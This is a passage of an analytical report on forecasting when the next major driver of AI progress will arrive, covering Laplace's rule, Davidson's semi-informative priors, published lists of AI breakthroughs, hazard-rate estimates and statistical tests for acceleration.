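The law gives a 50% chance of a wait longer than nine years, so nine years is not literally an upper bound. Alexander means that the law probably overestimates the wait, which is true only if research effort is growing faster than the difficulty of finding the next paradigm. The growth in the number of researchers doesn't establish this, because much of it took place during the nine years in which, given the event he chose, no equally important paradigm arrived. His point about AI doing research is stronger, because AI researchers would make future effort grow faster than effort did during the wait so far.

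### Davidson's trials

Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) gives a much more elaborate forecast from elapsed time and accumulated research. It forecasts AGI, which could arrive after several new drivers or without any, so its probabilities are not probabilities for when the next driver will arrive. But anyone forecasting a driver must decide, as Davidson did, what counts as an attempt at discovery.

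Davidson starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next trial a 1/(N + 2) chance of success if all N trials so far have failed. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the extra 2 as virtual observations. Someone who knows that success and failure are both possible reasons as if they had already seen one of each.

AI research began in earnest with the Dartmouth conference of 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI. The rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance in the 16 years to 2036. The rule is a discrete form of Lindy's law with 65 in place of t, so the chance of no arrival by 2036 is 65/(65 + 16), or 80%.

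The problem with this rule is that people at Dartmouth who applied it would have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability and within ten years with 91%. If they had counted months instead of years, the ten-year figure would have been 99%.

So Davidson replaces the 50% with a first-trial probability, his estimate of how likely success was on the first attempt. He also lets the number of virtual successes vary, which controls how much each failure lowers the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the estimate after n failures is

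1/(N + n/v)

If the first-trial probability is 1/100, then after 100 failures the estimate falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1,100 with a tenth of one. Davidson finds the update with ten virtual successes too small and the update with a tenth of one much too large, and he mostly uses one virtual success.

The first-trial probability affects the answer most, and he has to estimate it from loose comparisons. He lists 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields set out to build and eventually built, with a median completion time of 75 years. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 and a central value of 1/300, though he calls all his arguments fairly weak. With yearly trials, 1/300 gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The 64 failures have little effect at that value,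 since they only lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364.

Davidson then changes what counts as a trial. One alternative is a 1% increase in the field's total researcher-years to date. Another is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. The chance of AGI by 2036 changes as follows.

| One trial is | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
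| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Counting research inputs instead of years therefore raises the estimate by a factor of two to four. The researcher-year figure is higher because Davidson assumes that AI research grows by 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research as a whole, which gives about 2.6 times as many trials per year. There have also been 2.6 times as many failures, so the estimate only doubles. The computing figure is higher partly because spending on training was rising quickly, and partly because half the weight goes to models that start counting only when enough computing power to run a human brain became affordable, which discards most of the past failures. Overall, Davidson estimated 8% by 2036, with plausible inputs giving 1% to 18%.

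Davidson's researcher-year trial differs from the effort clock used above, which counts every researcher-year equally. He counts percentage increases in accumulated research, so a field with twice as much of it needs twice as much new work to complete one trial. He justifies this with Jones's model, in which ideas get harder to find, and with the assumption that each 1% rise in the level of technology has the same chance of producing AGI. If the field grows at a steady percentage rate, the number of trials per year is constant.

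Counting percentage increases as trials gives Alexander's original figure for the wait since the Transformer. With steady growth, each year since 2017 contributed the same number of trials, so doing as many again takes another nine years. Under this method, the growth rate matters only if it changes. Whether the median is 2.2 years or nine depends on whether the forecaster counts researcher-years or percentage increases. The dates of past transitions enter both calculations in the same way.

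One objection to Davidson's method is that a "first trial" has no clear meaning, since nobody at Dartmouth made a well-defined attempt at AGI that could have succeeded or failed. Davidson agrees that there is no single right way to define a trial. He avoids part of the problem by choosing the first-trial probability to fit a longer period, for example a 10% chance of AGI in the first 20 years. The forecast is then almost the same whether each trial lasts a month or a decade.

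But this doesn't help Davidson choose between years, researchers and computing power. Percentage increases also need a starting amount above zero, since the first researcher-year would otherwise be an infinite increase. For computing power, he starts from what one dollar would buy in 1956. That amount is arbitrary, but starting from $100 would raise the result by only about two percentage points.

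His example shows why some correction for effort is necessary. Suppose someone argues that people have tried to automate their work since 5000 BC. If every year since then counts as a full trial, the central estimate for 2036 falls from 4% to 0.2%. If each year instead counts in proportion to world population, the nearly seven thousand years count as 168 trials and the estimate is 2.9%.

Laplace's rule suits new drivers better than AGI in one respect, because some drivers have already arrived. If a forecaster starts counting after 2010 and treats the Transformer and reasoning training as two successes in 16 yearly trials, the rule gives a probability of (2 + 1)/(16 + 2), or 17%, that another will arrive in the next year. With so few real observations, the virtual ones still matter, but less than they do when there have been no successes.

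### Counting insights

The Median Group built a model that assumes AGI requires some number of fundamental insights, which extra computing power cannot replace. According to a review of forecasts by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, the model's inputs are how fast insights arrive and what share of the necessary ones researchers already have.

To estimate the pace of discovery, the Median Group listed discoveries at least as important as long short-term memory, a 1990s neural network design for processing sequences such as text, and fitted a straight line to the count since 1945. For the fraction of needed discoveries already made, users can enter their own beliefs or a Pareto distribution, which allows for the possibility that the fraction is tiny.

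This gives a 15% chance of AGI by 2100 and a median arrival date after the year 3000. The forecast is this late mainly because of the Pareto distribution. If the count starts in 1945, an exponent of 0.25 roughly reproduces Epoch AI's figures for 2050 and 2100. That exponent implies a 50% chance that AGI needs at least 16 times as many insights as researchers had found by 2022, which no list of past discoveries could support or refute.

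Epoch AI objects that the straight line may be too optimistic if researchers found the easy insights first, or too pessimistic if growing investment speeds up discovery.

Either objection could change the forecast greatly. With the exponent of 0.25, the median requires about 1,150 more years of discovery at the present rate. If the rate grew by 4.3% a year, in line with American research, researchers would make that many discoveries in about 90 years. If it fell by 1% a year, all future discoveries would never add up to more than today's rate would produce in a century, and there would be an 81% chance that AGI never arrived.

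The two effects could also cancel, as Alexander says they usually do. A straight line through 80 years of discoveries, during which the number of researchers grew enormously, would be evidence for that. But the Median Group assumed a straight line, and fitting one does not show that a curve would fit worse. The list is also vulnerable to hindsight, since someone has to judge which recent ideas will prove as important as the old ones.

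### Counting economic phases

Another model in Epoch AI's review applies the same reasoning to the world economy. It builds on work by the economist Robin Hanson, who divides history into foraging, farming and industry, each with a much faster growth rate than the one before. The next phase change would correspond to a transition, and AGI is a plausible cause.

The model measures time in doublings of world output. Foraging lasted at least hundreds of thousands of years and farming several thousand, but output doubled a similar number of times in each phase, about 8.9 and 7.5. It has doubled about ten times since industry took over. These counts give some support to measuring time in doublings rather than years, although two completed phases are very little evidence. Growth may also have accelerated smoothly from farming to industry, in which case there was no second transition to count.

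Suppose the number of doublings in a phase follows an exponential distribution, which means a constant hazard per doubling. Starting from a standard uninformative prior and using all three numbers, which add up to 26.4, the chance that the industrial phase lasts for s more doublings is

(26.4/(26.4 + s))²

The median wait is 11 more doublings, or about 220 years if output keeps doubling every 20 years. If the forecaster knew that the hazard was one change per ten doublings, the median would be seven doublings. It is longer because uncertainty about the hazard gives the forecast a heavy tail, as in Ord's derivation of Lindy's law. The tail is thinner here than under Lindy's law because the forecaster has two completed waits as well as the present one.

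If the number of doublings instead follows a Pareto distribution, the same data and a similar prior give a median of about 175 more doublings, up from 11, and a quarter of the probability lies beyond 10,000 doublings. Even 175 doublings would multiply world output by more than 10^52, which is hard to believe on physical grounds. That is a good reason to prefer exponential waits, although the two past phases fit either distribution.

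The forecasts differ less over short periods. The chance of a phase change within two doublings, or about 40 years, is 14% with exponential waiting times and 5% with Pareto waiting times.

### How the AGI forecasts have aged

Epoch AI compared these models with forecasts from Metaculus, a platform that combines many people's predictions. The figures are chances of AGI or similarly transformative AI.

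| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's trials | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Median Group's insights | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Economic phase changes | 3% | 8% | 21% |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 29% | 63% | 83% |

The three models produce similar estimates, which are very different from the forecasters'. This similarity is weak evidence, because all three models leave out how capable AI systems already are and spread much of the probability over later centuries. Epoch AI suggests that these long tails represent futures in which AGI needs several breakthroughs that nobody has foreseen.

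Opinion has since moved further from Davidson's 8% by 2036. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* reports that the Metaculus forecast for "strong AGI" is now 2033, and that the AI Futures Model, which is based on the details of AI progress, predicts fully automated coders by 2031. Some FAI scholars believe that systems such as Claude Code already meet looser definitions of AGI. An 8% forecast isn't wrong just because the event later looks likely, and Davidson offered his figure as a starting point for people to update. In 2021 he thought his near-term probabilities were too high because they ignored how far AI systems were from AGI, but ignoring the state of AI now makes them look too low.

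FAI also mentions analysts who think AGI is one or two technical breakthroughs away, perhaps in long-term memory or learning continuously from experience. In their view, the date of AGI depends largely on the hazard of the next driver, which Davidson's model does not estimate.

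## The record of past transitions in AI

The most direct way to estimate the hazard of the next driver is to count the past ones. Several writers have published lists of AI's main breakthroughs, but the lists are short and differ in which events they include.

### The published lists

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander lists six advances that led to today's language models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with several layers of artificial neurons) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning models in 2024.

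In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) count "three major breakthroughs in 14 years". The first is AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and started the deep learning boom. The second is the Transformer, from 2017, and the third is large language models, whose wave of research they date from 2022.

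Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* lists four breakthroughs: AlexNet, the Transformer, human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. The Computing Community Consortium's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) divides the whole history of the field into four successive paradigms, without dates: symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems that encoded specialists' expertise as rules, statistical machine learning, and today's deep networks and foundation models.

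Part of the disagreement is about how big a change must be to count as a transition. The Consortium's last paradigm covers everything from AlexNet to reasoning models. Dhar (2024), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, identifies shifts by how AI is used rather than by method, and counts pretrained models as a shift because they turned AI from a set of single-purpose applications into a general-purpose technology.

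The lists also mix dates of invention with dates of impact. Alexander puts language models under 2017, together with the Transformer. Lu and colleagues treat them as a separate breakthrough, because the Transformer at first improved classification and translation, and fluent conversation came later. For 2022, Alexander lists human feedback, while Lu and colleagues list language models. If a driver is the method behind most capability gains, both 2022 entries are doubtful, because companies were still getting most of their gains from more pretraining.

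Recent events also get more detailed treatment than old ones. Alexander lists nothing between 1967 and 2010, then four events in 14 years. Yet in that gap researchers popularised backpropagation (1986), which is still the standard way to train neural networks, and invented long short-term memory (1997). He listed only ancestors because he wanted to know how far back the family tree of a future AGI might branch off from that of language models. Knowledge-based systems dominated applied AI in the 1980s, but they are missing because they left no descendants among today's models. Any list of ancestors will undercount old drivers in this way.

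### One transition, several dates

Even where the lists agree on an event, its date can be uncertain by a year. The arrival of reasoning training could be dated to the release of o1-preview in September 2024, but the timing of the acceleration in performance depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90% acceleration in April 2024 on its own index, which combines many benchmarks. On the time-horizon measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the acceleration is 40% and comes in October 2024. That measure tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the tasks take people.

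A LessWrong post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, tests how stable the break is by refitting the lines thousands of times, each time with a random fifth of the data deleted. The median break falls around April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and several models without long chains of reasoning are already on the faster trend. One possible explanation is that companies began reinforcement learning on checkable tasks before they released models that visibly reasoned. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), gives a later date, saying that this kind of reinforcement learning became a standard major stage of training in 2025.

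By December 2026, somewhere between about one and nearly three years had passed since the last transition. A forecast based on elapsed time is proportional to the time passed.

The transition to reasoning models shows up clearly in most of the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no break. The three that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. The report also warns that companies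 changed several things within a few months, including the computing power models use when answering, so "reasoning" here refers to all of those changes together.

### Candidates since 2024

Anyone counting transitions up to December 2026 has to decide whether another has already happened. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026), the software developer Simon Willison sees three turning points: the coding agents of November 2025, the models of June and July 2026 that could pursue a goal persistently with whatever tools they had, and a leap in 3D modelling and game design that autumn. He is undecided about a fourth.

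These are jumps in what models can do for a user, and Willison doesn't tie them to new training methods. *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) calls the November 2025 models incremental improvements that crossed an "invisible line" between often making mistakes and being reliable enough for daily work. Steady progress within one driver will produce many jumps like this.

AI's growing role in AI research is a more serious candidate. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline period as March 2024 to October 2025, so a forecaster who counted this as a transition would date it to October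 2025.

The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Even if the doubling is accurate, it does not quite make AI assistance a new driver. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI accounts for 0.8 out of 2, or 40% of current progress, which is a large share but not a majority. The hazard equation also already includes work by AI systems in research effort, E. An AI system that finds a better pretraining recipe improves an existing driver, as a human researcher would, so counting its work as a transition too would count it twice.

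Other candidates are still proposals. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues for continual learning in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Reasoning training needs tasks that a computer can check and that thousands of copies of a model can attempt in parallel, which rules out tasks such as running an election campaign or founding a company. Patel proposes that models learn from their work after release. For example, a model could be trained to predict, without the record of a long session, what it would have predicted with that record. More speculatively, a model could build simulations of a user's work and practise in them, which Patel calls "dreaming" and regards as a possible fourth axis of scaling. He imagines that by the end of 2027 AI could improve mainly through experience on the job, which would be a new driver in the sense used here.

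Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued at a conference in July 2026 that training on a fixed stock of human data has reached its limit. He expects the next generation of AI to learn from actions, observations and rewards (金, 2026, *强化学习之父*, in Chinese). Freethink suggests video or data from robots as the next source of training data.

Past experience gives little reason to trust any particular proposal for the next driver of AI progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls predicting true paradigm shifts "near impossible" and distinguishes them from the evolution of the current paradigm, which is easier to forecast. If one of these proposals succeeds, historians who date transitions by invention might later date this one to 2025 or 2026. The most recent part of the record is therefore the least complete, even though writers divide it into the shortest periods.

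### Estimating the rate

None of these lists includes an estimate of the hazard rate. The estimates below are this report's own calculations from the lists' dates, and they assume a constant rate.

Three breakthroughs in 14 years, as Lu and colleagues count them, suggest a rate of 3/14, or 0.21 a year. The exact 95% interval for a Poisson count asks which rates are compatible with seeing three events. At the lower end, three or more events would have only a 2.5% chance of happening. That is the case when the expected number is 0.62. At the upper end, three or fewer would have a 2.5% chance, which requires an expected number of 8.77. Dividing both by 14 years gives

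0.04 to 0.63 transitions a year

The mean wait is therefore somewhere between 1.6 and 23 years. The chance of an arrival within two years is between 8% and 71%.

This interval is too favourable, because the 14 years begin with AlexNet. An event chosen as the start of the window is certain to fall inside it, so it provides no evidence about the rate. Leaving out AlexNet gives two transitions in 14 years, and an interval of 1.9 to 58 years for the mean wait. The table applies the same rule to the other lists. The Consortium gives no dates, so its row starts from the Dartmouth conference of 1956.

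| List | Transitions after the first | Years observed | Estimated mean wait | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing Community Consortium | 3 | 70 | 23 years | 8.0 to 113 |
| Astral Codex Ten, from 1955 | 5 | 71.9 | 14 years | 6.2 to 44 |
| Astral Codex Ten, from 2010 | 3 | 16.9 | 5.6 years | 1.9 to 27 |
| Lu and colleagues | 2 | 14 | 7.0 years | 1.9 to 58 |
| Freethink | 3 | 14 | 4.7 years | 1.6 to 23 |

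The three lists that start with deep learning give similar estimates, but their agreement is weak evidence because they share most of their events. The intervals also cover only random variation under a constant rate, not the disagreement about what to count, which alone moves the estimated mean wait from about 5 years to 23.

### Are transitions speeding up?

Pierre-Simon Laplace's trend test checks whether events bunch towards the end of a period. If the rate is constant, each event is equally likely to fall anywhere in the period, so the average date should be close to the midpoint. The test measures how far the average is from the midpoint, in units of the distance that chance alone would typically produce. For n events at times t₁ to tₙ in a period of length T,

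U = (average of the tᵢ − T/2) / (T/√(12n))

A positive U means that events came late in the period, as they would if the hazard were rising. If the rate is constant, U falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time.

Alexander's list from 2010 has events after 7, 12 and 14 years, and the period up to December 2026 is 16.9 years long.

1. The average event time is (7 + 12 + 14)/3, or 11 years.
2. The midpoint is 8.45 years, so the average is 2.55 years late.
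3. The typical chance distance is 16.9/√36, or 2.82 years.
4. U is 2.55/2.82, or about 0.9.

A constant rate would produce a value at least this far from zero more than a third of the time. The list from Lu and colleagues, with events 5 and 10 years after AlexNet, gives a U of only 0.2.

Alexander's full list looks more like acceleration. Counting from 1955, the later events come after 12, 55, 62, 67 and 69 years. Their average is 53 years and the midpoint of the observation period is 36, which gives a U of about 1.8. A constant rate would produce a U at least this far from zero about 7% of the time, so the result falls just short of significance at the 5% level. A forecaster who had decided in advance to test only for acceleration would use a threshold of 1.64, which the full list exceeds.

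But that result depends on the choice of events. Adding backpropagation and long short-term memory lowers U to 1.6, and removing human feedback lowers it to 1.3. Both values are below even the easier threshold. The 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010 produces most of the apparent trend, and much of that gap reflects Alexander's purpose in making the list.

### Does effort explain the dates better?

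A more specific comparison is between a constant hazard and one that grows in proportion to research effort. Suppose effort grows at a continuous rate g. If the hazard follows it, an event late in the period is more likely than an early one. Taking the number of events as given, the likelihood ratio compares how well the two models predict their dates. Each event contributes

gT·e^(g·tᵢ) / (e^(gT) − 1)

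and the ratio is the product over all the events. Above 1, it favours the hazard that follows effort.

If effort grows at 20% a year, Alexander's events in 2017, 2022 and 2024 contribute factors of 0.48, 1.31 and 1.96 to the likelihood ratio of the effort model to the constant-rate model, which comes to about 1.2. The 2017 event, the Transformer, came so early that it fits the effort model worse than a constant rate, while the later two fit it better. At 30% a year, the Transformer counts more heavily against the effort model, and the ratio is about 0.7. Someone who began with even odds between the two models would end up at 55% for the effort model with 20% growth and 40% with 30% growth.

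Small changes to the list matter more than the choice between the models.

| Events after 2010 | Effort grows 20% a year | Effort grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, 2022 and 2024 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Without human feedback (2022) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Dated to the month of release | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| With AI-assisted research added in October 2025 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

The monthly calculation uses the dates of the Transformer paper (June 2017), ChatGPT (November 2022) and o1-preview. Dating events by month instead of year is enough to turn slight evidence against the effort model at 30% growth into slight evidence for it. Adding one disputed event roughly triples the ratio to 3.5, which is still modest evidence.

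A growth rate of 11% a year fits Alexander's yearly dates best, but its ratio is still only 1.5. Much faster growth fits poorly. If effort had grown by 50% a year, a proportional hazard would have put half of the transitions in the last 17 months of the period, where the list has none, and the constant hazard would be favoured by about 12 to 1. That would be evidence against strict proportionality, which assumes an effort elasticity of 1 and no rise in difficulty. It would not show that effort is useless, because the dates can only help estimate the hazard's net growth, which duplicated work or rising difficulty could hold below the growth of effort.

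### Whether there are discrete events to count

These calculations would be pointless if AI progress came from a steady accumulation of small improvements, and there is a good case that it does. The efficiency gains that Amodei describes are mostly small and frequent. In one public contest, participants made training a small language model 15 times faster with 21 separate changes to almost every part of the process. The Transformer also developed gradually, since researchers were using attention, its central mechanism, for translation about three years earlier. On this view, "the Transformer" is historians' name for one part of a continuous process, and a list of transitions reflects how they name things.

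In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the progress came from small improvements. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues replaced individual components of a small modern Transformer with older versions and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same performance. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying them together, including the gain from switching away from long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, predicted a total factor of 21.7, but the measured total was only 7.9.

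The missing gains came from scale. The researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with computing power. They estimate this advantage at a factor of about 77 at the computing budgets of 2017 and 352 at those of 2023. The "Chinchilla" scaling rule of 2022, under which developers train smaller models on more text with the same amount of computation, contributed a factor of 3.7, and all the other improvements together contributed a factor of 2.6.

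These factors multiply to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, where equal percentage gains count equally, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total and the Chinchilla rule for most of the rest. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been more "punctuated" than it appears from smooth trends, with long periods of refinement between rare changes in architecture.

The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures are long extrapolations, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap with Transformers. The total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, but even if small improvements accounted for all of that shortfall, the Transformer's share would still be 59%. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out reasoning training, for which Epoch AI's separate trend lines are the best evidence. Those trend lines are less decisive than they look,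 because several smoothly accelerating curves fit the same data almost as well.

The results also explain how one invention can look like continuous progress. Someone who compares each year's best model with an LSTM will see efficiency improve by about 63% a year, because companies keep training larger Transformers. The same models show no yearly improvement when compared with an ordinary Transformer. A smooth trend in performance is therefore compatible with very few new ideas. The Transformer was a discrete invention but did not produce a sudden jump in capability, which favours dating transitions by when the method was invented.

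A forecaster who dates transitions by invention can't be sure that the list includes the most recent one. A method whose advantage grows with scale can look unimpressive in small experiments, or even worse than the method it will replace, and researchers may need years and a great deal of computing power to recognise its importance.

Freethink accepts that there were discrete breakthroughs but argues that each was the first large-scale use of a new source of data, and that the underlying ideas were all available by the 1990s. AlexNet used a large collection of labelled images, the Transformer used the text of the web, human feedback used people's ratings, and reasoning training used programs that check answers. Without the Transformer, another design might have learned the same things from the web. As evidence, the essay cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting a different architecture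 until it performed about as well as a Transformer on the same data.

That example shows that the Transformer has substitutes, though the LSTM results suggest that those available in 2017 would have needed far more compute. If Freethink is right, the dates of past transitions still hold, but their connection with research effort is weaker. The hazard would then depend on when new data becomes available and when computers become powerful enough to use it, and researcher-years would be the wrong unit for measuring waiting time.

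## How many transitions it takes to detect a changing hazard rate

Tests on the dates of AI's past transitions can't distinguish a constant hazard from a rising one, which is unsurprising because each list has only two to five events after the first. Li and colleagues work out how long a record an observer with almost every other advantage would need to detect the difference.

### The cube-root law

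Li and colleagues ask how many ideas must arrive before an observer can tell whether the hazard is constant or rising, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong in either case. In their test, ideas arrive one at a time, and either the hazard stays the same or each idea, starting with the first, multiplies it by a fixed factor. The observer knows the starting hazard and what the factor would be if it is rising, sees the exact date of every arrival, and decides after a number of ideas chosen in advance.

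The answer depends on ℓ, the natural logarithm of the factor. If each idea raises the hazard by 31%, ℓ is ln(1.31), or 0.27. For small ℓ, the number of ideas is approximately

n = 3.19 · ℓ^(−2/3)

An observer learns very little from the first few ideas because waiting times vary so much. Even under a constant hazard, one of two waits is at least nine times as long as the other in one case in five, so a 31% rise is hard to detect. But the rises compound. After k ideas the hazard is e^(kℓ) times its starting value, and the next wait adds an average of about (kℓ)²/2 to the evidence, measured as a log-likelihood ratio. Over n waits this adds up to roughly ℓ²n³/6, because the sum of the first n squares is about n³/3. Doubling the number of waits therefore gives about eight times as much evidence. For a given amount of evidence, n³ is proportional to 1/ℓ², so the number of waits needed is proportional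 to ℓ^(−2/3).

Under full automation, effort is proportional to A, and ℓ is the step size multiplied by a − β. Li and colleagues set a − β to 0.39, using values from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The table compares the formula with their exact results for ideas of four sizes. The last column shows how far A has risen by the time the observer can decide.

| Each idea multiplies A by | Each idea raises the hazard by | Ideas needed (formula) | Ideas needed (exact) | Total rise in A |
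|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.4% | 129 | 130 | 3.6-fold |
| 1.1 | 3.8% | 29 | 30 | 17-fold |
| 2 | 31% | 7.6 | 9 | 512-fold |
| 10 | 145% | 3.4 | 5 | 100,000-fold |

The formula underestimates how many large ideas are needed because it assumes that ℓ is small. With doubling-sized ideas, the chance of error is still 6.4% after eight ideas and drops to 3.3% after nine.

Five tenfold ideas would multiply A by 100,000. In Li and colleagues' illustrative calendar, A at first doubles about every 4.5 months, and the fifth tenfold idea arrives after 25 months on average, little more than a week before the model reaches infinite acceleration. If progress instead consists of 1% ideas, the observer can decide after 6.6 months, with ten months left.

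A falling hazard takes about as many transitions to detect as one rising by the same factor, but far more years. Suppose the mean wait starts at five years. Nine transitions then take on average about 19 years if each raises the hazard by 31%, 45 years if the hazard is constant, and 167 years if each divides the hazard by 1.31. So if new drivers are becoming harder to find faster than effort is growing, people now working on AI are unlikely to see enough transitions to detect the decline.

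### What a real forecaster doesn't know

Nobody knows what AI's hazard was at the start of the record. A forecaster has to estimate it from the same few waits, so each wait can be compared only with the others and not with a known baseline. In the sum of squares, each wait then counts by its distance from the middle of the record instead of from the beginning, which cuts the total to a quarter. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that an unknown starting rate therefore requires about 1.59 times as many ideas, 1.59 being the cube root of 4. Scaling up their exact figures gives about 14 doubling-sized ideas or 8 tenfold ones.

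The forecaster also doesn't know ℓ. Li and colleagues show that no fixed number of ideas is enough if ℓ could be any positive value. A very slow acceleration produces almost the same waits as a constant hazard, so a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time will miss it nearly 95% of the time. The forecaster therefore has to choose the smallest acceleration worth detecting before starting to count.

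Alexander's list since 2010 contains three completed waits. With three waits, the same test's chance of error falls to 5% only if the hazard rises more than fivefold with every transition, even if the forecaster knows the starting rate. A hazard that doubled with each transition would greatly change any forecast for the next decade, but a forecaster could not reliably detect it from three waits.

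The test's 5% false alarm rate also holds only if the forecaster runs it once. Repeating it after every new transition raises the rate. The test assumes, too, that the hazard has been rising since the start of the record. If the hazard began to rise only when AI systems started doing a large share of the research, most of the past waits contain no evidence about the acceleration.

### Effort and difficulty rise together

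Suppose a forecaster did have enough transitions to measure the trend. This would still not show how much research effort matters. Each transition raises ln A by the step size s, so after n transitions the hazard equation becomes

ln h = constant + a·ln E − β·s·n

Effort raises the hazard and past transitions lower it, but both ln E and n have been rising. If effort grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year and a tenfold transition arrives every five years, then ln E rises by 1.5 and s·n by 2.3 from one transition to the next, so ln h changes by 1.5a − 2.3β. That difference is the ℓ of Li and colleagues' test, and it is all we can learn from a trend in the dates.

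If the hazard turns out to be constant, every row of this table fits equally well.

| Effort elasticity a | Difficulty exponent β | Immediate effect of doubling effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | hazard doubles |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | hazard rises by 41% |
| 0.1 | 0.065 | hazard rises by 7% |
| 0 | 0 | none |

The first three rows have the same returns ratio, r = 1.5, so they give the same hazard when research effort grows steadily, but different hazards if companies suddenly double or halve their research. In the last row, research effort has never affected the hazard.

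Effort and past transitions don't rise exactly together, which gives the forecaster slightly more evidence. If a and β are large, the drop in the hazard after each transition makes the waits more regular than under a constant hazard. That regularity would be evidence against the last row. But a hazard that rises because the current driver is running out also makes waits regular, whether or not effort matters.

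Much larger data sets have the same problem. *Estimating Idea Production* gives a rule of thumb that when ln E and ln A have a correlation ρ, n data points are worth only (1 − ρ²)n for separating a from β. In American data on researcher numbers and productivity from 1948 to 2014, the correlation is 0.974, which reduces 67 yearly points to about three. The best estimate of a is 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, and a statistical test cannot rule out zero. Five transitions in AI with the same correlation would be worth about a quarter of one data point.

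A forecaster can still estimate the ratio r despite this problem, because it is possible to measure how fast one series grows relative to the other even when both grow together. But r describes the effect of effort only if effort has an effect, and the forecaster has to get that assumption from a source other than the two series.

### Spending follows success

The hazard equation treats effort as a cause of transitions, but transitions also increase effort. Funding for AI rose dramatically from about 2012, the year of AlexNet, according to Wikipedia's *AI winter*. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold a year.

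Effort that rises after a transition can look productive when it isn't. Suppose the hazard is constant and unaffected by effort, but investors triple their spending after every transition. If effort starts at 1, it averages 1 over a decade without a transition. In a decade with a single transition after three years, effort is 1 for three years and 3 for seven, so it averages 2.4. Someone who compares the two decades will find that more effort goes with more transitions, although the transition caused the extra effort.

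Counting only the effort that came before each transition removes this error. But this doesn't correct for investors spending more because they can see that a field is close to a breakthrough. Effort then rises before the transition, and both have the same cause. Effort can instead look less useful than it is if most of the new money goes to the latest driver and not to the search for its successor.

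When spending follows success, the effects of effort and difficulty also become harder to separate. If every transition multiplied effort by exactly the same factor, as in full automation, ln E would be linear in n, and no number of transitions could separate a from β.

Economists usually deal with reverse causation by finding an instrument, something that affects progress only by changing effort. *Estimating Idea Production* looked for one for computer chess and found none that was convincing, so it warns that its estimate of the effect of effort there could be too high or too low.

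### Periods that differ in hidden ways

The hazard may differ from one period between transitions to the next without following the regular pattern assumed so far. In some periods, the next method may already exist in an obscure paper but not yet have been tried by anyone with enough computing power, while in others researchers may have no new method within reach.

Hidden differences between individuals can make the average hazard fall even when no individual's hazard does. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives an example of two groups with constant hazards of 0.06 and 0.01. If 80% of the population is in the high-hazard group at the start, the average hazard starts at 0.05. Members of that group tend to leave sooner, so the low-hazard group makes up a growing share of the survivors. The average falls to 0.037 after 25 units of time and to 0.014 after 75.

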